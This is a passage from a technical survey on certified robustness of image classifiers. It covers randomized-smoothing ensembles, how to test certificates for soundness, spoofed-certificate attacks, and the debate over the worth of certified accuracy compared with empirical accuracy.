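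Like the certifier in CEAR, this one samples in two batches. It uses 100 noisy copies of x to pick the candidate class and 100,000 new ones to compute p, the lower confidence bound on that class's probability. The chance that p exceeds the true probability is at most α, here 0.001. If p is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

The second batch has to be new because the candidate was chosen for doing well on the first. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate class, p is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.63. If all of them do, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, the largest possible with these settings. A larger value in a results table points to different settings or an error.

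### Why averaging can enlarge the radius

Random noise changes the top class's lead over its rival. Averaging k networks leaves the mean lead unchanged but makes the lead vary less, because the networks don't all respond to the noise in the same way. If the correlation between their responses is ζ, the variance of the lead falls to (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k of its value for one network.

Suppose there are two classes and the lead is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The top class has probability Φ(m/s), and the exact radius is σm/s. For a single network with m = s = 1, the probability is 84% and the radius is σ. Averaging ten networks with pairwise correlation ζ = 0.5 reduces s to 0.74, which raises the probability to 91% and the radius to 1.35σ. At this correlation, adding more networks can't raise the radius above 1.41σ. Averaging identical networks leaves the radius unchanged.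 If the mean lead is negative, averaging makes the wrong class win more consistently.

In an example that Horváth and colleagues fitted to real networks, going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Drawing 50 times as many noisy copies for a single network raised it by only 28%, because extra copies only bring p closer to the true probability. The table shows measured results for ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.5) and three on ImageNet (σ = 1.0).

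| Dataset and training method | Average radius, one network | Average radius, ensemble | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0, one network | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 22.0% | 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 35.0% | 37.2% |

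Consistency training rewards a network for giving similar outputs on different noisy copies of the same image. Horváth and colleagues report that every ensemble had a larger average certified radius than its strongest member. In contrast, the weighted votes tested by Mangal and colleagues never certified more than the best single model. Each certified accuracy was measured on 500 images, so the smallest gain in the table, 1.6 percentage points, amounts to eight images.

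### Shortcuts that save computation

Certifying one image with ten networks takes about a million network evaluations. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number with a cascade-like rule. They run the networks in a fixed order, and if the first K agree, they average only those K and skip the rest. The certificate remains valid because the rule is part of the base classifier F̄, and smoothing can certify any fixed base classifier. With K = 5, an ensemble of ten networks kept its average radius of 0.583 and ran 1.59 times as fast. The deployed ensemble must use the same K as the certifier, or the certificate will apply to a different classifier.

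Some certifiers draw samples in stages when the target radius is known in advance, for example 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then 120,000 noisy copies of the input. They stop as soon as a stage shows whether the radius can be certified. Any of these four stages could produce a false certificate, so each must use α/4 instead of α, the stated limit on the probability of a false certificate. A tester should check for this correction, because without it the probability could be almost four times α.

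### What counts as a violation

One verified counterexample refutes a deterministic certifier, but not a smoothing certifier, which guarantees only that each run issues a false certificate with probability at most α. With α = 0.001, up to about 10 false certificates are expected in 10,000 runs. The actual number is usually smaller because the radius formula is based on the worst possible base classifier. Even if p is too high, a real ensemble may be robust well beyond the radius that its true probability supports.

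The limit of 10 is calculated from the number of inputs tested, not the number certified. If an ensemble certifies only 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs, 10 false certificates are 0.5% of those issued. The share of certificates that are false can therefore exceed α without violating the guarantee.

Suppose every run had the full 0.1% chance of error. A test set of 10,000 would then contain 16 or more false certificates about 5% of the time, and 21 or more about once in 600 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation if a tester confirms 21 violations.

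The tester can also certify x again with new noise. If the certified radius is too large, each new run repeats the mistake with probability at most 0.1%, so a second certificate that also covers the violating input suggests a fault in the code or the method. The tester must fix the number of runs in advance, because at an input where each run has a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of issuing at least one.

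### Confirming the label at the new input

A tester can confirm a violation in a cascade by running the models once at the new input x′, but a smoothed ensemble's label at x′ depends on probabilities that the tester can only estimate. Suppose the original class has probability 0.52 at x′. If the tester samples 100 noisy copies, that class will still get fewer than half the votes about 31% of the time, so the label will seem to have changed when it hasn't.

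The tester should therefore draw new noisy copies of x′ and compute a lower confidence bound on the new class's probability. If this bound is above one half, no other class can be more likely, and the label has changed at the chosen confidence level. If no class reaches one half, the tester has to check whether the difference between the two leading classes is larger than chance would explain.

Violations caused by unlucky samples are hard to confirm because they tend to be near-ties. Suppose the top class has probability 0.900 at x, but an unlucky sample gives p = 0.905. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.655 instead of 0.641. Even for the worst base classifier, the rival class has a probability of only 51.2% at the edge of the certified ball. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, confirming the violation requires about 549 votes for the rival, but the expected count is only about 512. With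 100,000 copies, the expected count of about 51,200 exceeds the required 50,500 or so.

Each candidate has to be checked with fresh noise, because an attack on a smoothed ensemble usually averages gradients over a batch of noisy copies of the input, and the resulting perturbation may work only for that batch. The confidence level also has to account for the number of candidates, since testing 1,000 candidates at a 0.1% error rate each would produce about one false alarm.

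### Why the base classifier and the noise must stay fixed

The radius formula depends on the worst base classifier having a flat boundary, which requires the same noise level at x and x′. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) proves that if the levels differ, the worst boundary is a sphere, so the formula no longer applies.

In high dimensions, a small difference in the noise level used at nearby inputs can make a certificate false, because Gaussian noise has a nearly constant length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it by about 27.7, give or take 0.35. With σ = 0.45, the distance is about 24.9. Suppose a base classifier returns "cat" at points farther than 26.3 from x and "dog" at closer points. With σ = 0.5, almost every noisy copy of x gets the label "cat", and the formula certifies a radius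 of about 1.8. But if the ensemble uses σ = 0.45 at an input right beside x, almost every noisy copy of that input gets the label "dog".

Súkeník and colleagues calculate how far the noise level can fall from one input, x, to another, x′, before no certificate is possible, however close the inputs are. If the top class has probability 0.999, the level at x′ must be at least 90.8% of the level at x for MNIST, 95.3% for CIFAR-10 and 99.4% for ImageNet. Certifying any nonzero distance requires the levels to be even closer. They conclude that methods published in 2020 and 2021 by Alfarra, Eiras, Chen and their colleagues, which choose the best noise level for each test image, report invalid certificates. Alfarra and colleagues later acknowledged the problem and tried to fix it.

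A valid method has to limit how fast the noise changes. Súkeník and colleagues require

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖

and calculate a radius for the most extreme noise levels that this allows. In their experiments r is 0.01 or 0.02, so moving an image by a distance of 1 changes the noise by at most about 1% or 2%. The method certified more than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.5. Numerical problems prevented them from using it on ImageNet.

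The models in an ensemble may still have different noise levels, as long as each model's level is the same for every input. One can certify the smoothed models separately and combine them with a valid vote. Each model's certificate is false with probability at most α, so with three models the combined certificate is false with probability at most 3α.

### Checking the aggregation in CEAR

Sadig and colleagues train five networks per ensemble. Each learns from the class probabilities of a separately trained teacher network instead of from plain labels. In the full version of CEAR, the training noise varies by up to 50% above or below a base level. They test both the weighted average of class probabilities and a geometric median, which is the probability vector with the smallest total distance to the networks' probability vectors.

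Variable noise in training doesn't invalidate the certificates, because the networks are fixed by the time certification starts. The certification algorithm uses one noise level, and the voting weights, set on separate validation data, are the same for every test input. The weighted average therefore meets the proof's condition. The geometric median does too, because it is also a fixed function of the networks' outputs, but the printed algorithm covers only the weighted average.

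CEAR adds further noise at prediction time to hinder attackers, but the printed certification algorithm leaves this noise out, so the code needs checking. The proof allows extra noise if its distribution is fixed and independent of the smoothing noise, but the certifier and the deployed ensemble must draw it from the same distribution. The code also needs checking for predictions made from a single noisy copy, which the certificate does not cover because it applies to the most likely class over many noisy copies.

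Second, Sadig and colleagues write that they use the median when the networks are confident and the weighted average when they are not. This is harmless if a fixed rule makes the choice separately for each noisy copy, because the rule is then part of the base classifier. A rule that chose between two smoothed ensembles once, based on x, would have the same fault as the cascade, since the choice could change inside the certified ball. Their experiments test the two methods separately, so this doesn't affect the results below.

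The table shows certified accuracy for the single smoothed network, for SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble, and for three versions of CEAR.

| Dataset, σ and radius | Single | SWEEN | Median, same training noise | Weighted, same training noise | Weighted, varied training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5, 1.0 | 77% | 84% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| MNIST, 0.5, 1.5 | 39% | 50% | 55% | 51% | 58% |
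| CIFAR-10, 0.25, 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 51% | 47% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0, 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| TinyImageNet, 0.25, 0.2 | 18% | 17% | 27% | 29% | 31% |

The weighted version with varied noise does best at large radii, but on MNIST at radius 1.0 it is slightly worse than the single network. The results don't separate the benefit of combining networks from that of the teacher, because Sadig and colleagues don't report the certified accuracy of each member. The comparison with SWEEN also needs care because, according to Horváth and colleagues, SWEEN's original evaluation ignored sampling confidence and so gave no certificates for individual inputs.

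At least one entry in the full results must be wrong. The single network's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, but any input certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4. Another entry gives the weighted version 5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. That radius is 4σ, which is larger than 100,000 copies can certify at α = 0.001 even if all of them receive the same prediction. Every other entry at 4σ or above is zero.

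Sadig and colleagues also report that attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 succeeded on 46% of CIFAR-10 images against CEAR and 96.56% against the single network. They attacked the single network directly, but for CEAR they built attacks against one member at a time and then tried them on the ensemble. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how CEAR would withstand a direct attack, and the experiment doesn't test the certificates.

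### Majority votes over random weights

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, define an infinite ensemble from one trained network. Each evaluation adds Gaussian noise to the input and the network's weights, and the ensemble returns the most frequent class. They choose the noise level σ once per classifier, as the largest value that lowers accuracy by about 2 points on MNIST or 5 on the other datasets.

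This meets the proof's condition. The weight noise has the same distribution at every input, so each class has a fixed probability at each noisy copy. If p is a lower bound on the top class's probability and r an upper bound on its nearest rival's, the radius in their experiments is

R = σ√(−2 ln(1 − (√p − √r)²)).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, this gives about 0.51, compared with 0.64 from the formula of Cohen and colleagues. That formula applies here because its proof allows the base classifier to be random in this way. The certificates of Jin and colleagues are therefore valid but smaller than necessary. However, they don't apply to a deployed system that draws one set of random weights and keeps it.

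Their theory bounds the ensemble's error under attack, and the bound depends partly on the spectral norms of the weight matrices. They therefore add a training penalty that reduces these norms by making the network's outputs less correlated. The penalty increased training time by 0.5% to 3.3%. They report high accuracy and a modest increase in the certified radius on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image for the first two datasets and 10,000 for the others.

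### Spoofed certificates

An attacker can also mislead users without making any certificate false. The attacker moves an image beyond its certified radius, to a point surrounded by a large ball in which the ensemble always gives the same wrong label. The ensemble then issues a valid certificate for that label, which is a spoofed certificate rather than a violation.

Suppose two images, x and x′, have different labels and certified radii R and R′. If both certificates are true, the balls with those radii around the images can't overlap, so the images must be at least R + R′ apart. If they are closer, at least one certificate is false, even if x′ lies outside the ball around x. A tester can apply this check to any such pair, but has to allow for a chance error in either certificate.

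*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents GhostCert, an attack that produces spoofed certificates with fairly small changes to the image. The attacker knows the networks and the noise level. GhostCert first divides the image into regions with a segmentation model and selects those that matter most to the classifier. It then uses PGD to change only these regions, increasing the average loss over a batch of noisy copies. In a targeted attack, it instead reduces the loss for a label the attacker has chosen.

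The comparison is with the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein introduced in 2020. It makes large changes to the whole image and uses three penalties to hide them. The penalties keep the change smooth, limit the shift in each colour channel's mean, and make the change similar across channels.

The researchers tested both attacks on ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks with consistency training, built by the method of Horváth and colleagues. For each noise level, they used 100 ImageNet images that the ensemble classified correctly and certified. They limited the ℓ2 size of GhostCert's changes to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. At σ = 0.25, the highest success rates were:

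| Type of attack | GhostCert | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | About 100% | About 40% |
| Targeted | Over 80% | Just over 20% |

An untargeted attack counted as a success if the ensemble misclassified the image. A targeted attack also had to produce a certificate for the chosen label, so only the targeted rates directly measure spoofing. GhostCert's targeted success rate was lower at σ = 0.5 and 1.0.

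Vo and colleagues state that the attack does not invalidate any certificate. Their two illustrated examples are consistent with this, because the distortion is much larger than the sum of the radii in every case.

| Image | Attack | Radius of original, R | Spoofed radius, R′ | R + R′ | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Shadow Attack | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 13.28 |
| First | GhostCert | 0.40 | 1.23 | 1.63 | 4 |
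| Second | Shadow Attack | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 12.94 |
| Second | GhostCert | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 6 |

The repeated value of 1.23 is the largest radius that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. If those were the settings, the classifier gave every noisy copy the wrong label in three of the four cases. A spoofed radius can thus reach the maximum, so a large radius is not evidence that the label is correct.

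The distortions listed for GhostCert are upper limits. Its algorithm scales the change to the full limit and then removes the parts outside the selected regions, which can make the change smaller. The first image has a listed distortion of 4, and its two certificates would contradict each other only if the actual distortion were below 1.63. A tester should measure the final image's distortion to rule this out.

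Valid certificates also limit where spoofing is possible. At σ = 0.25, even with 100,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.95, so a change of size 2 is large enough to leave one certified ball and reach the centre of another. At σ = 1.0, the radius can reach 3.81, and a change of size 2 can't alter the label of any image with a valid radius above 2. This may partly explain why spoofing succeeds less often at higher noise levels.

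An attack that fails to obtain a certificate can still make the classifier abstain. GhostCert did this on 84% of the images in targeted attacks on a single smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and a limit of 2. Vo and colleagues count these abstentions as denial of service. They are not violations, because an abstention means only that the samples didn't establish a label with enough confidence.

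## Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack

Even if a paper reports only its total CRA and ERA, a reader can tell that some certificates are false if the ERA is below the CRA. Only false certificates can cause this, because they raise the CRA without making the model more robust. The other two causes of a difference push the ERA above the CRA. An incomplete certifier lowers the CRA by withholding certificates from robust inputs, and a weak attack raises the ERA by missing adversarial examples.

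### How to read the sign of the gap

Consider the test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Let s be the share of the test set that has no certificate but survives the attack, and let v be the share that has a certificate but on which the attack succeeds. Inputs with a certificate that also survive count towards both figures, so they cancel:

ERA − CRA = s − v.

The share s includes both robust inputs that the certifier could not prove robust and fragile inputs that the attack missed. The share v contains only false certificates. False certificates that the attack misses count towards both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so they do not affect the difference between the two.

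If the ERA is below the CRA, v is larger than s, so at least one certificate is false. The gap, CRA − ERA, is a lower bound on v. If the ERA is above the CRA, s is larger than v, but v may still be well above zero.

Suppose an ensemble has an accuracy of 90% and a CRA of 60%, and an attack breaks 10% of the inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. Then v is 6 percentage points. The ERA also depends on how many the attack breaks among the 30% of inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly but does not certify.

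| Uncertified correct inputs that survive | s | ERA | ERA − CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 points | 84% | +24 points |
| Half | 15 points | 69% | +9 points |
| A fifth | 6 points | 60% | 0 |
| None | 0 | 54% | −6 points |

The attack finds the same number of false certificates in every row. A reader who saw a CRA of 60% and an ERA of 84% would probably conclude that the certifier is sound but incomplete. The attack could break half of all the certificates (30 percentage points) and the ERA could still equal the CRA. The comparison is most sensitive when accuracy equals CRA, as in four of the 2018 cascades, because s is then zero and a single violation puts the ERA below the CRA.

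The evaluator should therefore compare the results input by input and count the inputs that have both a certificate and a successful attack. This requires no further runs once the certifier and the attack have both run on the whole test set. It is impossible if the evaluator runs the attack first and passes only the inputs that withstand it to the certifier. The CRA then cannot exceed the ERA, however many false certificates the certifier would have issued for the other inputs.

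### When the two figures are comparable

An ERA below the CRA proves unsoundness only if both figures refer to the same model, inputs, radius and norm. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists a TinyImageNet network with 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.30% accuracy under AutoAttack. These figures don't prove unsoundness, because the certified accuracy covers only the first 500 test images. Over the full evaluation, networks trained the same way had an average certified accuracy of 27.61%.

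Figures from the first 500 images can also be too low. For a downscaled version of ImageNet, De Palma's figures are 5.6% on the first 500 images and 14.12% on average in the full evaluation. So large a difference is very unlikely to arise by chance, so those 500 images are probably not a random sample.

Comparing accuracies measured under different norms causes a similar problem. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces BRONet, a Lipschitz network with a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Its accuracy is 68.8% under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2/255. But that attack can change all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255, about three times the certified radius.

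An ℓ∞ attack of radius a on an input with d values stays inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r only if a√d ≤ r. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 36/255 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes up to about 0.65/255. An attack within that limit could refute BRONet's certificates.

### Current figures for single models

The best current ℓ∞ results for ordinary ReLU networks come from training that combines adversarial examples with interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. The final ranges give a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each other class, and training is designed to raise this bound.

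Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, add a teacher, a network with the same architecture that they first train on adversarial examples alone. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at x′) + α · IBP loss,

where x′ is an adversarial example against the student and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. After training, they certify the student with α,β-CROWN. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses a teacher but matches its internal features instead of its output probabilities.

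The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs, and dashes mark figures not available for comparison here.

| Norm and radius | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
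| ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 81.5% | – | 71.2% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | BRONet | 81.6% | – | 70.6% |

AD-CERT's 65.08% is about the same as the certified accuracy reported for the large 2018 cascade at the same radius, but the cascade's figure counted false certificates. SortNet, a network with a special Lipschitz architecture, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.39%). This is also higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under attack, so SortNet is more robust than AD-CERT if both figures cover the full test set and SortNet's certificates are true.

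For the ℓ2 norm, *LipNeXt* (2026) gives the highest certified accuracy in the table. If its certificates are true, its accuracy under any ℓ2 attack of radius 36/255 must lie between 71.2% and 81.5%.

The teachers' "about 0%" is based on only ten images per teacher. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier for up to 1,000 seconds on each image and certified none, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. De Palma's larger test supports their conclusion for CIFAR-10. On 500 images, the verifier certified 1.2% for a similar teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255. These teachers are examples of Brau and colleagues' general point that a model can be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it.

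Stronger models without certificates exist at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, reports robust accuracies of 27% to 64% and ordinary accuracies of 82% to 94%. The best published robust accuracy is therefore at least 64%, though a better attack could lower that figure. At 2/255, the highest figure in these studies is 73.62%, for a network that Melis and colleagues trained with the teacher term alone. *VanillaBench* uses an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, about three and a half times 36/255, so its ℓ2 results are not directly comparable with those of the Lipschitz networks in the table.

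Higher accuracy under attack does not imply higher certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup at 2/255 and measured 69.97% accuracy under attack and 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with 68.38% and 65.20% for AD-CERT. They acknowledge that more tuning might bring CC-Dist closer to De Palma's figure.

### Loose bounds and training for certifiability

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, distinguish two possible drawbacks of incomplete certifiers. The certifier may fail to certify robustness that the model has, and training the model to suit the certifier may make it less accurate and less robust. Comparing AD-CERT with its teacher gives a rough estimate of each effect. The split below is calculated here from the published totals.

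| ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy | Survives attack but uncertified | Lost in training for certifiability | Teacher's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.08% | 3.31 points | 4.02 points | 72.41% |
| 8/255 | 35.84% | 0.85 points | 5.30 points | 41.99% |

The third column is an upper limit on the accuracy lost to loose bounds, because it also includes fragile images that AutoAttack missed. α,β-CROWN would eventually decide every image, but loose bounds slow it down, and an image it cannot decide in time gets no certificate. The fourth column assumes that AutoAttack is equally effective against the student and the teacher. If it misses more adversarial examples for the teacher, the true loss from training is smaller.

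So training accounts for most of the gap at 8/255. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most another 0.85% of the test images for AD-CERT. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also uses accuracy under attack as an upper limit on what complete verification could certify. A network trained with IBP alone comes even closer to this limit. The BRONet paper lists one with 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack, but that network classifies only 48.9% of unattacked images correctly. A small gap between ERA and CRA therefore does not show that a model is good.

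At 2/255, the split depends on the method. CC-Dist's accuracy under attack is about 2.6 points lower than its teacher's, and on another 6.2% of test inputs CC-Dist withstands the attack but has no certificate.

The two drawbacks also trade off against each other. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the IBP loss on TinyImageNet, accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

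These effects explain only part of the gap to the strongest models without certificates. At 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher has no useful certificates either, yet it is 22 points below the 64% in *VanillaBench*. Differences in network size, training data and training method could all contribute. Certification may still be indirectly responsible for some of this gap, because larger networks are much harder to verify.

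### The dispute over what certified accuracy is worth

Mangal and colleagues (2023) argue that only a proof can end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. They prove that a model's accuracy under any attack of the stated size is at least its CRA.

Their proof's only assumption about the data is that the true label stays the same within ε of every natural input. If the model correctly classifies and certifies an input, and an attacker moves that input by at most ε, the moved input gets the same label, which is still correct. The model's accuracy on the moved inputs is therefore at least its CRA. A test set only estimates the CRA for future inputs, but the error is small. AD-CERT's measured CRA is 65.08%, and with 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 63.9% on its CRA for future inputs, at 95% confidence.

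Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They stress that a wrong label can be certified. In their example, a classifier that returns the same class everywhere with probability 0.75 certifies every input but is useless. A single certified prediction would not reveal this problem, but the classifier's CRA would, since it would be 10% on a balanced ten-class test set.

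The two papers contain theorems that seem to contradict each other because they assume different attackers. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a model answers only when it can certify the input, no input it answers is an adversarial example. They assume an attacker who moves the input by at most ε, so the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same label. Cullen and colleagues state that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. They also consider an attacker who moves the input further and obtains a spoofed certificate. They accept the guarantee for the limited attacker, so the disagreement is over how much that guarantee is worth when actual attackers may ignore the limit.

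Cullen and colleagues give several reasons to think a certificate is worth little. Certified radii are often so small that some imperceptible changes fall outside them. A certificate in one norm may cover very little in another, as the conversion from 36/255 to 0.65/255 shows. Rotating or shifting an image can change it greatly in every norm but still look harmless. Publishing a certificate can also help an attacker by showing which part of the input space to skip.

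Their larger worry is that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, which would make certificates "security theater". They concede that partial protection is better than none, but argue that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit.

Mangal and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms in their 2023 paper. They treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement, since a model without it cannot be safe against an attacker with more freedom. The methods also extend to some other changes, such as rotations, where a certifier can bound the angle instead of the pixel values. They argue that no certifier could directly cover similarity as people judge it, because it has no formal definition. They concede that the practical impact of this research is unclear and that certified defences are not widely used.

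Accuracy is the other point of dispute. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) write that the wide gap between the best empirical and certified defences has severely limited the use of certified ones. At 8/255, AD-CERT misclassifies 46% of unattacked images, while its teacher misclassifies 26%.

Mangal and colleagues reply to such objections with a theorem that Leino published in 2023. If inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly, and is robust and passes a simple Lipschitz test at each one. The trade-off is therefore avoidable in principle, but the theorem doesn't show how to train such a function. Leino notes that approximating it with a standard network takes more capacity than robustness alone requires. Adding capacity has not been enough so far. *LipNeXt* reports that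 scaling its network further raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

At 8/255, someone choosing a model can have roughly 36% to 40% certified accuracy, or roughly 64% accuracy under existing attacks without a certificate. A new attack would have to lower the uncertified model's accuracy by more than 20 further points to remove its advantage. Drops that large do occur, as with the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, but that defence's combination rule hindered gradient attacks, and adversarial training does not.

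### What a paper reporting ensemble CRA should disclose

Both sides of this dispute take it for granted that the certificates are true. For an ensemble, readers can check this only if the paper gives enough detail:

- The exact combination rule, including the order of the models and the output when none of them certifies the input, with a proof that the rule preserves soundness.
- The norm, the radius in original pixel units, and how the evaluators chose the test inputs. The CRA and the ERA should use the same ones.
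- The number of correctly classified inputs in each of four groups: certified or not, and broken by the attack or not. The paper should also give the number of certified but misclassified inputs and how many of those certificates the attack broke.
- The accuracy and CRA of every constituent model, and how often they certify the same inputs. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that certified models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what an ensemble can gain.
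- The attack's objective, steps and restarts, and its success rate on an ensemble with planted violations.
- The certifier's version, numerical precision and time limit, and the number of inputs on which it ran out of time.
- Whether the guarantee holds for every input, with a stated probability per run, or only on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues combine their proxy with randomized smoothing and approve 72.35% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, compared with 70.06% for smoothing alone. The higher figure comes with the weaker, average guarantee, so a table should not rank the two as if they were the same measure.
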